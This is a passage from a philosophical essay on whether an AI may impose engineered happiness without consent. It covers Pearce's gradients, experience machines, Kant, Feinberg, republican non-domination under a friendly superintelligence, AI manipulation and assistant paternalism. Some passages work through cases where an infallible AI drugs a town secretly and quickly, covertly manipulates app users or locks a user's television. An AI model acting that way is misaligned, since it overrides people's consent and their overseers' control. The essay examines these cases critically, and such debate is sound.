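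Suppose a woman's mood now ranges from −10 to +10. Pearce might raise that range to between +20 and +40 (the numbers are only an illustration). A quarrel with her sister would take her from 35 down to 24, and making up would bring her back, so she would still have a reason to make up. Under uniform wireheading she would stay at 40 whatever happened, even during a kitchen fire. Pearce compares his proposal to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. In a comment on his website, HedWeb (2026), he adds that tomorrow's worst moods could be better than today's best. If bliss never varied, mood could no longer work as a signal, and perhaps AI that feels nothing would take over that role.

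Pearce offers a second reason for preferring gradients. Some utilitarians have imagined utilitronium, which is matter rearranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In a passage that Qualia Computing's *Low-Dose Ibogaine for Hedonic Tone Augmentation* reproduces, he suggests that the idea doesn't appeal to people partly because they don't expect to survive the process as themselves. With gradients, a woman whose mood ranges from 20 to 40 can keep her job, her opinions and her relationship with her sister.

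This is Pearce's main answer to the charge that he is offering people the lotus. He told Joy that a higher set-point doesn't oblige anyone to change their values, relationships or preferences. In 2014 he expected most preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy people's preferences and not only please them, to accept it too, provided the change was safe and cautious. But he immediately told Joy that this was "the homely story I tell a conservative audience" and that in practice life would change beyond our imagination. Someone who agreed to the homely version would not have given informed consent to that larger change.

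The evidence that gradients would work is thin. Pearce points to Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation who feels almost no pain or anxiety and is unusually cheerful. She shows that a person can live an ordinary life with a very high set-point. But she has also said that she sometimes notices a burn only when she smells it, so a milder signal doesn't automatically protect people the way pain does. Pearce wants researchers to study people like her for such drawbacks.

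### Real lives in virtual worlds

Bramble observes that many people who would refuse Nozick's machine would happily enter a communal one with their friends and families. They seem to object to being alone more than to being in a machine. This suggests a way to defend engineered worlds without relying on hedonism, by arguing that people could have real friendships and achievements there.

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, because they consist of processes in actual computers, have effects, and don't vanish when a user stops believing in them. Not every virtual thing is a genuine example of what it resembles, since nobody can drive a virtual car to work. But a virtual calculator really calculates, two people who meet in a virtual café have a real conversation, and a novel written in a virtual world is a real novel.

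Chalmers thinks Nozick's experience machine misleads people about virtual worlds because its users' experiences are chosen in advance, so a user who seems to be writing a poem isn't really writing one. In an ordinary virtual world, people make choices that affect what happens, usually alongside others doing the same. He concludes that life there could in principle be as good as life outside, though some people might miss nature or their physical bodies.

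The argument covers only people who know they are in a virtual world. Suppose an AI moved a woman into a virtual copy of her town while she slept and replaced her neighbours with mindless characters. The streets would be real digital streets, but she would be wrong about nearly everything she cares about.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher recommends a virtual utopia for people if machines take over their work. By this he mainly means a life of games and other low-stakes activities, whether or not they take place on a computer. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but uses a club instead, which takes real skill even though nobody needs the ball in the hole. Chess players have kept improving long after computers surpassed them.

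Danaher gives up the dependence of others on one's work, which many people value. A doctor who cures a child has done more than win a difficult game. Danaher answers that AI may take those stakes away anyway, so people should ask which good lives would remain. He also makes consent part of the utopia by borrowing Nozick's idea of a framework in which people form communities of their own choosing and can leave them.

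Nick Bostrom takes the problem further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world whose practical problems technology has solved. People there would lose more than paid work. They wouldn't need to exercise if a pill made them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains. Parents might find that a robot looks after their baby better than they do. Even Danaher's games could lose some of their point if a player could acquire a grandmaster's skill overnight.

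Bostrom still finds several things worth having, and he gives pleasure a large place among them. People could also have experiences with rich content, such as understanding something beautiful, do things for their own sake, and set themselves challenges. Some tasks also need a particular person. If a man promised his grandmother that he would look after her garden, a robot can't keep that promise for him, even if it does the work better. Such tasks depend on memory and on ties to other people, which Odysseus's men lost when they ate the lotus. Bostrom's world could therefore contain a great deal of pleasure without being a lotus-eater scenario, but an AI that supplied only pleasure would not create that world.

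### From good for people to good to impose

None of this yet permits an AI to make anyone happy by force. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, divides classical utilitarianism into three claims: we should make the world as good as we can, the world gets better only when the creatures in it become better off, and they become better off only through a greater balance of pleasure over pain. Someone who believes all three and owns a machine that reliably produces pleasure might reason as follows.

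1. A person's life goes better exactly to the degree that it contains more pleasant experience.
2. The machine would give people more pleasant experience than they would otherwise have.
3. One should do what is best for people.
4. So the machine's owner may put people in it, whether or not they agree.

If premise 3 is as strong as it sounds, the conclusion is too weak, and the owner *must* put them in.

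Chalmers, Danaher and Bostrom reject the first premise because all three think things other than pleasure can make a life good. Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonist would amend it, and could then deny that the machine is best. Bramble accepts the first premise, except that he discounts repeated pleasures, and doubts the second because of love. Silverstein accepts both, but he separates his hedonism, which is a theory about what is good for a person, from any theory about what people ought to do. Crisp does the same, and says that a hedonist about well-being can recognise moral values that have nothing to do with pleasure. Either of them can therefore reject the third premise. Nozick asked whether people would choose the machine, and these replies to him defend choosing it.

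Pearce's position on consent is less clear. He usually speaks of ending *involuntary* suffering, and he expects parents to pick happier genes for their children. But he also told Joy that humans in their present form "should be reprogrammed or retired", and he pictured the last people to refuse as victims of an ideology or a personality disorder, which gives him little reason to respect their refusal.

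Pearce's own ethics would also change the argument, because he is a negative utilitarian who always puts preventing suffering first and uses happiness only to break ties. Critics reply that painlessly destroying the world would prevent all future suffering. Pearce knows this objection well and says he doesn't plan to do that. He is wary of classical utilitarians for a similar reason. In a comment in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he wrote that a superintelligence might convert people into pure pleasure and that classical utilitarianism, applied on a cosmic scale, seemed to require it.

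A utilitarian can accept all three premises about the ideal case and still oppose forcing happiness on people in practice. Whoever runs the machine may misjudge what people enjoy. People who expect someone to seize them will live in fear, and a power to make others happy by force will attract those who want to use it for something else. Bentham argued similarly that a legislator who tried to end drunkenness through punishment would cause more misery than the drinking did, and that adults generally know their own interests better than officials do.

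### An AI that never errs

These practical objections look weaker if we assume the AI never makes a mistake. It would then know what each person would feel in the machine and be right about what makes a life good, so the objection that it might be wrong would no longer apply.

The objection from fear depends on how the AI imposes happiness. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and the machine adds 5 points a day to the life of each person inside it. If the AI takes one person and the other 999 each lose 1 point a day to dread, the town is 994 points a day worse off. If it takes everyone in a single night without warning, the town gains 5,000 points a day and nobody is left outside to be afraid. Fear therefore counts against imposing happiness slowly and in public, but it gives the AI a reason to act quickly and in secret. Warning people first would not change the result much. Nozick himself remarked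 that a few moments of distress are nothing compared with a lifetime of bliss.

The objection about abuse also fails if the AI never errs. Such an AI won't misuse its power, and once everybody is in the machine, nobody is left to follow its example. People still have a reason not to build or authorise such a system, because they cannot tell whether an AI never errs or just never doubts itself.

The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Silverstein quotes, gives utilitarians a way to set such cases aside. He argued that nobody has to decide an imaginary case in practice, and that our moral intuitions suit ordinary situations and are unreliable in very unusual ones. A utilitarian who follows him can want both people and machines to treat a refusal as final, because those who make exceptions whenever they feel certain will do more harm than good. That policy is sensible for any AI that people are likely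 to build, but it is justified by the chance of being wrong, which the imaginary case rules out. A utilitarian who accepts the three premises therefore has to say that the AI in that case should go ahead while people beg it not to.

Rejecting hedonism is not enough to avoid this conclusion. Suppose a good life requires real friends, knowledge and achievement. An AI that never errs could find a lonely man the right friends and work and force him to take them up, and his life would be better. The argument works with any theory of well-being in the first premise, so anyone who wants the man's refusal to count even when forcing him would improve his life has to reject the third premise.

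## The case that consent matters even if people end up happier

Four traditions in moral and political philosophy give reasons to respect a person's refusal even when ignoring it would make them happier. John Stuart Mill wanted people to develop their own judgement. Immanuel Kant objected to treating a person's will as something to be shaped. Joel Feinberg thought adults have a right to rule their own lives, and republican philosophers object to living at another's mercy, however kind that other person is. These reasons are separate, so a way of making people happier may conflict with one but not another.

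### Individuality, respect and sovereignty

Mill was a utilitarian, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that people should choose their own way of life. He thought that the abilities to judge and decide, like muscles, grow only with use, and that someone who lets others pick his plan of life needs no ability except imitation. Mill granted that others might guide such a person down a good path and keep him out of harm's way, but he asked what the person would be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that built houses, fought battles and said prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace the people of his day with them.

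Mill's argument protects consent only indirectly. He valued choosing largely for what it does to people, so an AI might serve his purpose by overruling them. For example, it could deny people engineered pleasure even if they wanted it, and make them plan their own days. If individuality matters only because it makes people happy in the long run, an AI that found a better way to make them happy would remove the reason to value it.

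Kant's objection applies whatever the effects. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that we must never treat people merely as means. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lender can't agree to this plan, because it works only if the lender doesn't know about it. The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill draws from such cases the test of whether the other person had a real chance to agree or refuse.

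Good intentions don't make up for a lack of consent. Suppose a man is tired of his wife's worrying and secretly stirs a calming drug into her tea every morning. She feels better, but he has treated her worry as a fault to repair. It was a judgement about her life, which he could have answered or come to share. Kant thought we have a duty to make others happy according to their own idea of happiness, with exceptions only for small children and the insane. In a 1793 essay, he wrote that the greatest despotism imaginable is a government that decides how its subjects ought to be happy, as a father does for his children.

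Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, compared a person to a sovereign state in *Harm to Self* (1986). It would be wrong to annex a badly governed country even if the neighbour annexing it would govern it better. Likewise, a competent adult has the right to decide matters that mainly concern himself, and that right is just as strong when the matter is trivial or the decision foolish. If a colour-blind man refused a safe, free cure and a doctor gave it to him in his sleep, the doctor would have violated that right even if the man enjoyed the new colours for the rest of his life. Feinberg's comparison is less helpful for influence that involves no physical intrusion. Countries broadcast into one another all the time, and it is hard to say when a broadcast violates sovereignty.

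### At the mercy of a kind master

In the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in one's choices at will. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains that the Romans considered a slave unfree even if his master was kindly and let him do as he liked, because he could do so only while the master was willing. Philosophers often picture a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit adds that if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, anyone who walks through does so with the doorkeeper's permission.

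On this view, contentment can't make someone free. If freedom meant only that nothing stops a person from doing what they want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to love prison. Pettit takes this objection from Isaiah Berlin and considers it devastating. It applies directly to the lotus, since under that definition a guard who fed it to the prisoners would be freeing them.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, turns the idea against the hope for a superintelligence that cares about people. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in 1970 as saying that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Some people like the prospect. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that we want to be the family pet and have someone take care of us all the time. Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster even if the owner never mistreated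 us. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets his argument out in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Interference is arbitrary in this sense when nothing forces whoever interferes to respect people's interests as those people judge them.

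Nearly everyone accepts premise 1 if freedom means being able to do what one likes. But premise 2 relies on Pettit's stricter sense of freedom, which makes premise 1 less obvious, because someone might reasonably accept a master's power in exchange for a cure for cancer. Sparrow acknowledges that in some circumstances people perhaps should agree to become an AI's pets, though he says the benefits would have to be spectacular. His argument therefore gives a strong reason against building such a machine, but very large benefits could in principle outweigh it.

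Sparrow defends premise 3 against several proposals for making the machine safe. An AI that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. One that asked what we wanted and then carried it out would be better, but we would depend on its continuing to ask. Citizens also depend on their government to listen, but they can overthrow one that stops. He says that power must be "hostage to reason" in this way, but people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to hold it hostage. Even an AI that was certain never to want to harm us could still do so if it wanted to.

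Another proposal is to build an AI that cannot want such things. Sparrow doubts that it would be an agent or that anyone could build it, and he fears that fixed motives would lock in a wrong idea of our interests. Luck replies that most people can't form a wish to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Pettit's theory may leave more room for this design than Sparrow does. Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit accepts an internal check on a powerful person if it makes them unable to act, as a phobia does. An AI similarly unable to drug a town would not dominate it in that way, although anyone able to rewrite the AI might.

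The comparison with pets shows how someone can be well fed, fond of their master and unfree. A dog can move freely around the house only while its owner allows it, and Sparrow expects that people would try to please the AI as dogs and cats try to please us. But owners also breed, buy and sell their pets, which a friendly AI need not do, so part of the distaste for being a pet may come from those practices rather than from being treated kindly under another's power. The comparison also understates the loss, because people would have careers and constitutions to give up, which dogs don't.

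### Rules that people can enforce

Republicans accept some kinds of power. In one of Simpson's examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to wait at least 24 hours after he asks for it before returning it. The friend's interference isn't domination, because the man set the terms. It would be domination if the friend imposed the same delay because he had decided it would do the man good.

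Pettit proposes that people control their government by limiting what officials may do through law and entrenched rights, challenging decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and choosing who holds office. Those who dislike a law can then attribute it to bad luck rather than a hostile will. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican liberty to AI, uses Pettit's older term "antipower" for the reciprocal power people need over those who govern their lives.

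Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intelligence. He tests a superintelligence with limited authority against six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to correct it or shut it down, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. It fails four, and he thinks better institutions might solve two of these failures, but that public justification and non-domination call for new theory. He also finds that checks which normally work independently would weaken together, because each relies on people being able to tell what the system is doing. This is one author's argument about a hypothetical system, and it assumes a huge gap in ability.

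People sometimes control experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who knows no medicine can change doctors after a run of bad results. But Rost points out that this works only if people can assess the results for themselves, and the lonely man with the implant would keep answering 10 no matter what else went wrong. Rules for an AI that engineers happiness would need some evidence of success other than the contentment of the people under it.

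### Does the argument rule out every strong protector?

If Sparrow's reasoning works, it seems to apply to more than AI. Luck replaces the superintelligence with God and finds that every step still holds. God could interfere in our choices, we could not overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone who would be glad if a good God existed must therefore reject part of the argument. The same is true for perfectly benevolent aliens far more advanced than we are, and Luck finds it suspect to wish they didn't exist.

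Luck's own solution is to give up premise 1. He thinks we should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while someone good and wise could still step in when that was right. He imagines a decadent humanity that decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. A friendly AI that stopped the attack would dominate humanity, but he thinks this would clearly be better than the attack going ahead. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children proper care without some power to dominate them.

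The case of the aliens shows that some domination can be worth accepting if it stops people from harming others. It doesn't support domination by an AI that wants to make people happier, since the lotus-eaters attack nobody. The comparison with God also leaves out that people don't decide whether God exists, whereas those who build a superintelligence place everyone else under its power, including people who never agreed to it.

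Simpson's objection is more damaging. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. Any two of them together could interfere with him, but no master could do it alone, and they have no plan to. If kindness never counts as a check, the slave is still at their mercy, and so is anyone whose neighbors could gang up on them. Only other people could provide protection, and they could gang up too. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. If so, non-domination can't be what separates life under a superintelligence from life in a village.

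In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) answers this kind of worry by distinguishing an agent who can interfere from people who might one day form such an agent. Neighbours who could combine against someone, but don't know that the others would join in, don't yet dominate him. Racist customers in a café, however, do dominate a visitor if each knows that the rest would back him in telling the visitor to leave. The distinction doesn't remove the worry about a superintelligence, which would be a single agent aware of its own power.

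Simpson still has a point about goodwill. He describes a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, who draws water in a village where people once lynched Dalits for using the well. The villagers now reject caste completely, and he no longer thinks about the danger. Most people would say he is freer than before, although only the villagers' convictions have changed. Simpson takes this to show that freedom depends partly on the virtue of others. A friendly AI would then also leave people freer than a hostile one would, but its friendliness could not replace the controls that Pettit asks for.

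### Influence without force or lies

Few AI systems have the power Sparrow imagines, and most of what people worry about today involves no threat. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of such cases, defining manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use this definition among others in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They explain that hidden influence matters because people can't consent to it if they don't know about it, and may fail to resist it even when they would want to.

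Suppose an app works out from a woman's typing when she feels lonely, and then tells her that a new episode of her favourite series is ready. The message is true, no one forces her to watch, and she has a pleasant evening. She believes she stayed in because she felt like it, but the app had picked the moment when she was least likely to consider anything else. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would say that the app undermined her autonomy even if the evening did her good.

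In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He objects on Kantian grounds that the manipulator treats people as puppets. He also makes a welfarist objection, similar to Bentham's argument about legislators, that people usually know their own interests better than the manipulator does. This second objection would fail against an AI that never made mistakes.

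Both accounts have difficulty with borderline cases. When a country puts everyone on its organ donor register unless they opt out, registrations rise sharply because people don't bother to change the default. Carroll and colleagues note that some consider this kind of nudge beneficial, while others think it harms people by bypassing their deliberation. An AI's lack of human intentions raises another problem. A recommender system might learn to exploit people even though its designers never wanted it to, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be deliberate or can be merely reckless.

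### Which ground covers which route

These ideas apply unevenly to the four ways around consent.

| Route | Mill | Kant | Feinberg | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Imposing the pleasure* | Objects if it replaces choosing | Objects | Objects, however small the dose | Object to the power to do it |
| *Engineering a yes* | Objects if it discourages thought | Objects | Objects if the yes isn't voluntary enough | Object if it misrepresents the options |
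| *Wearing down refusal* | Objects | Objects if someone aims to get around the refusal | Mostly allows it | Object only if the person can't get away |
| *Changing the person* | Objects if it narrows them | Objects unless they can weigh reasons for the change | Objects unless they agreed first | Object to the power to do it |

Feinberg has the clearest objection to the spiked punch, because guests should decide for themselves what they drink. Mill has a much weaker one, since one drunken evening doesn't stunt anyone's judgement. A republican would worry that the host could spike the drinks whenever he liked, even at parties where he didn't. If a website hides its refusal button, a Kantian can object that the company relies on visitors not stopping to think. Republicans can object too, because Pettit counts misleading people about their options as a hindrance to free choice. They have less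 to say against a companion that keeps people through affection. In Pettit's view, someone who defers to another to win their love has a reason to defer that doesn't come from domination.

### A hundred small permissions

*Wearing down refusal* is the hardest route to condemn when it happens gradually. Suppose a woman uses an AI companion for 20 minutes a day. Every week it suggests adding two minutes a day, and she agrees. After two years, she spends 228 minutes a day with it, nearly four hours. She agreed to 104 small increases, each of which she could have refused or stopped, and nobody lied to her. But if the app had asked on the first day whether she wanted to spend four hours a day with it, she would have said no.

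Agreeing to every step is different from agreeing to the overall result, but the lack of consent to that result can't be the whole complaint, because people get into good things the same way. A man who borrows a guitar for a weekend may end up playing four hours a day without ever having decided to, and nobody has wronged him.

Unlike his guitar, her app might be following a plan. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system can't make someone addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could shift the person gradually to keep them engaged. If the app's suggestions of two minutes are part of a plan to reach 228 minutes, and she can see only the two minutes, the plan is covert and the objection from manipulation applies to the whole series. The paper also suggests that a system's behaviour looks planned if it changes in whatever way maintains or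 increases the system's influence on someone. To test for this, researchers could block the suggestions that lengthen her sessions and see whether the app finds others that do.

If it doesn't, and she simply drifted, the Kantian objection largely disappears. Feinberg would respect her 104 answers, and republicans would note that she can delete the app. Mill could still regret that she now makes fewer of her own decisions. That gives her a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't show that anyone bypassed her consent.

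### A gentle power and a world without a role

Alexis de Tocqueville described the same drift in a whole society. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he expected that any despotism arising in a democracy would be mild. An immense protective power would look after people's pleasures and manage their affairs, but unlike a parent preparing children for adulthood, it would try to keep them in childhood. It would seldom force anyone to act, but its many small, complicated rules would make even energetic people give up. He compared the result to a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as their shepherd. He didn't think voting would cure this, because citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose their master and then return to it.

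Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Amputation of Destiny" (2008) considers a more attractive version, the Culture of Iain M. Banks's novels, where superintelligent Minds run the great ships and the cities. People there are beautiful and healthy, can release drugs from glands in their own brains, and live for about four hundred years. Banks's Minds sometimes use people as pawns, but Yudkowsky's complaint would remain even if laws kept them from meddling. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have beaten the White Witch without the four children. A Mind can do anything important faster and better than a person, so people no longer have the leading role in their own history. Their games may be difficult but have no lasting consequences. He would prefer existing people to grow more capable themselves, at a pace that suits them, and decide later what other minds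 to create.

This loss is different from domination, because perfectly enforceable rules on the Minds would satisfy a republican, who objects to domination, and still leave people with nothing important to do. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about whether that is a loss. One asked to go to the Culture, and said that people who find life there meaningless should modify themselves and leave him alone. Another objected that if people can grow into Minds, the fastest will soon overshadow the rest. A third complained that Yudkowsky had listed his wishes without arguing for them. He replied that he could do little more for preferences this basic than share the images that prompt them.

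If most people would knowingly choose the Culture, losing their role in directing humanity's history is a reason for them to reconsider, but it doesn't entitle anyone to refuse on their behalf. However, they would also be choosing for people who want to keep that role, since humans can't direct their history only some of the time and leave the rest to Minds.

### Would they have agreed?

The fact that people would have agreed to something can help justify doing it without their consent when nobody can ask them, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. It is a weaker justification when asking is easy. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 residents would say yes to a plain question about a permanent mood implant. An AI predicts every answer with 95% accuracy and acts on its predictions without asking. It gives the implant to 95 of the 100 who would agree and 45 of the 900 who would refuse,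 so almost a third of the people who get it would have said no.

A perfect predictor would avoid these mistakes. A Kantian or a follower of Feinberg would still object, because correctly guessing someone's answer doesn't give them a chance to answer. If you are in the next room, a friend who knows you would lend him your car should still ask. If he takes it without asking, you have a complaint, but a much smaller one than if you would have refused.

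People sometimes justify acting without consent by claiming that the person would have agreed if they had been wiser. Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers can use this idea to ignore what people want while claiming to serve their "real" selves. An AI that reasons this way overrules the actual person in favor of an imagined, wiser one. Approval given after the change raises a separate problem, since the change may have produced it.

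### What if they never find out?

A benefactor that nobody noticed would cause no fear or resentment. Pettit thinks it could still dominate people, because domination depends on the power one agent has over another and not on how anyone feels. Someone who learns that another person had such power over her for years will see that she was unfree even while she didn't notice it. Pettit is answering the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who prefers to object to subordination. On his account, subordination exists only if people register the other's greater power in some way, so an unnoticed benefactor would subordinate no one. Kolodny also applies the idea only to relations between individual humans, so an AI might not count as a superior.

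Arthur Ripstein, a Kantian legal philosopher, offers a more everyday example. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your house, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You never learn of it and suffer no harm, but most people think he has wronged you. A hedonist can reply, following Hare, that our intuitions suit ordinary cases, in which intruders usually do cause harm. Examples won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether an act can wrong someone without ever affecting anyone's experience.

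Secrecy weakens the claim that people would have agreed, because an AI that expects them to agree seldom has a reason to hide what it is doing. Asking can spoil the benefit, as with a surprise party, but even then a friend can find out beforehand whether someone likes surprises. An AI that hides a change because people would object if they knew is acting on a prediction that they would refuse.

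## The case that an AI may overrule people for their own good

Most people accept that it is sometimes right to override someone's refusal. If a man hides a drunk friend's car keys, the friend may shout at him that night and thank him the next day. Defenders of paternalism start from cases like this and ask what other interventions they justify. An AI assistant would have far more chances to step in than a friend, because it may know someone's calendar, spending and heart rate at every hour.

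Suppose a librarian has told her AI assistant, which also controls her television, that she wants to be asleep by midnight. At half past twelve she finishes an episode of a crime series and goes to start the next one. The assistant could play it, remind her of the time, or switch the television off until morning.

### Kinds of paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines interference as paternalistic only if the sole reason for it is a belief that it will do the person good. The assistant would be acting paternalistically if it switched off the librarian's television so that she could get her sleep. If it did so because the noise was keeping a neighbour awake, it would still be overruling her, but not paternalistically.

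Soft paternalism allows interference only to make sure that someone is acting voluntarily and knows what they are doing. Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. Hard paternalism sometimes allows stopping him even then. A soft paternalist assistant would pause the series and tell the librarian the time, in case she thought it was still eleven. If she said she knew, it would play the episode. A hard paternalist assistant might still keep the television off.

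Paternalists also disagree about whether they may correct only a person's means or may replace the person's ends as well. Dworkin imagines someone who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float down. His mistake is about the facts, so a paternalist who corrects only means may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a paternalist willing to replace his ends may restrain him. The librarian wants to be rested and is going about it badly, so sending her to bed corrects her means. If she had decided that the series was worth a tired morning, sending her to bed would replace her end.

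It can be hard to tell which of these is happening, because what people want depends on when someone asks them. Economists often describe this with hyperbolic discounting. In the usual formula, a reward of size A that is D hours away feels worth A ÷ (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose the next episode is worth 4 to the librarian, a rested morning is worth 10, and k is 0.5. At half past seven in the evening, the episode is 5 hours away and the morning 12, so they feel worth 1.14 and 1.43, and she plans an early night. At half past midnight, the episode is immediate and the morning is 7 hours away, so they feel worth 4 and 2.22, and she presses play. She hasn't got any fact wrong. An assistant that stops her is acting on her earlier preference, and the formula doesn't establish that this preference was the right one.

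### What an assistant could follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an AI could follow. The assistant would treat the librarian differently under each.

| What the AI follows | What this means | At half past midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Plays the episode |
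| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | Plays it, perhaps after asking about her bedtime |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Lines up several more, because she usually watches them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Stops, if it concludes that she would want to |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Stops, if sleep is better for her |
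| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Depends on the values; under Mill's principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others, plays it |

Paternalism becomes possible when an AI follows people's informed preferences. Gabriel writes that this requires designers to put a "corrective lens or filter" over the preferences people actually show. Without the filter, the assistant only has to interpret the librarian, but with it the assistant can conclude that she is wrong about what she wants. An assistant that follows her interests need not consider what she wants at all.

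Gabriel has good reasons not to stop at revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them because they don't know better, are addicted, or give the future very little weight. People who have had few opportunities also learn to want less. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), researchers increasingly agree that revealed preferences are not enough, because someone may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so an AI should treat preferences as evidence of what underlies them. These arguments give an AI reason to doubt that a click shows what someone values, but much less reason to overrule someone who has thought about the matter and given an answer.

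A person can know every fact, reason perfectly and still want something terrible, so an AI that follows informed preferences might help people destroy themselves. Following their interests would rule that out, and Gabriel suggests as a rough limit that AI should not act against those interests. But an assistant could respect that limit by declining to recommend another episode, without locking the television. Gabriel prefers to align AI with principles that combine people's directions with some objective constraints. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that he defines values too vaguely for anyone to build a system around them.

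### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who objects to manipulation, is also a leading defender of nudges. He and the economist Richard Thaler define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing anyone's incentives. Employers use one when they enrol staff in a pension automatically and let them opt out. Dworkin points out that nudges are supposed to promote a person's good as she sees it, so they correct how she pursues that good.

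Sunstein's *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI systems that help consumers choose. He is concerned with internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves. His examples in *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (2024) include choosing a car or a household appliance. Suppose one car is £2,000 cheaper than another but uses £400 more fuel a year. A buyer who looks only at the price will be £2,000 worse off after ten years, and a choice engine could show him this before he pays. For the librarian, an engine might turn off autoplay on work nights but keep the play button working.

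Sunstein wants a high degree of personalisation and freedom of choice, because people care about different things. A nudge that helps one person can annoy another. For example, some households would pay not to receive the reports energy companies send to encourage saving. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, also considers engines that require consumers to take account of costs to others. Such a requirement is not a nudge, but it isn't paternalism either if its purpose is to protect other people.

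Sunstein argues in *Forcing people to choose is paternalistic* that people often don't want to choose, and that making them do so overrides that wish. This counts against having the assistant ask every time, as a critic might prefer. The librarian might well resent a question every night at half past twelve. She could avoid it by telling the assistant once what to do on such nights, though someone would still have to ask her that first question.

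### Coercion for a person's own ends

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges often do too little, and her book *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends state coercion where it works better. First Things' *Justifying Paternalism* quotes a review by Sunstein, who explains that Conly would judge each interference by its costs and benefits rather than by abstract ideas about the value of choice. She argues that people eat too much, borrow too much and save too little, and that introspection and care won't fix these habits. She would ban the production and import of cigarettes, for example, instead of pursuing individual smokers.

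*Against autonomy* (2014), a review of Conly's book, describes her view as a means-only paternalism that helps people reach goals they set for themselves. She does not want the state to tell people what to live for. By her standard, the assistant may lock the television if a lock gets the librarian to sleep more reliably than a reminder would and the librarian gains more from it than she loses.

Dworkin raises several objections in his review, *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, including one about punishment. The state can justifiably punish a reckless driver to deter people from endangering others, but Dworkin finds it a stretch to treat a motorcyclist who endangers himself by riding without a helmet like a bank robber. This objection is much weaker against an AI. Dworkin accepts that it leaves room for technical fixes, such as cars that won't start until the driver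 fastens the seatbelt, and a locked television is a similar fix. Machines could therefore coerce people without condemning or jailing anyone, which removes one reason for restraint.

Dworkin's other objections still apply. Conly treats liberty as one good among several, which an official may restrict now to gain more liberty, or more of another good, later. Dworkin replies that people can honour a value as well as promote it. Someone who honours honesty doesn't tell a lie to prevent two other lies. He also notes that many of Conly's examples assume people put health first. Some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and the American judge Robert Jackson kept working after doctors warned him it would shorten his life. An AI that promotes health, supposedly only to correct how people pursue their own ends, may be giving them a ranking of ends that isn't theirs.

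### Paternalism in a health app

Health apps already come close to overruling people for their own good. In *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, Kühler (2021) asks whether software can be paternalistic, since it has no intentions and no idea of what is good for anyone. He thinks it can, if it pursues a goal that its programmers have defined as the user's good.

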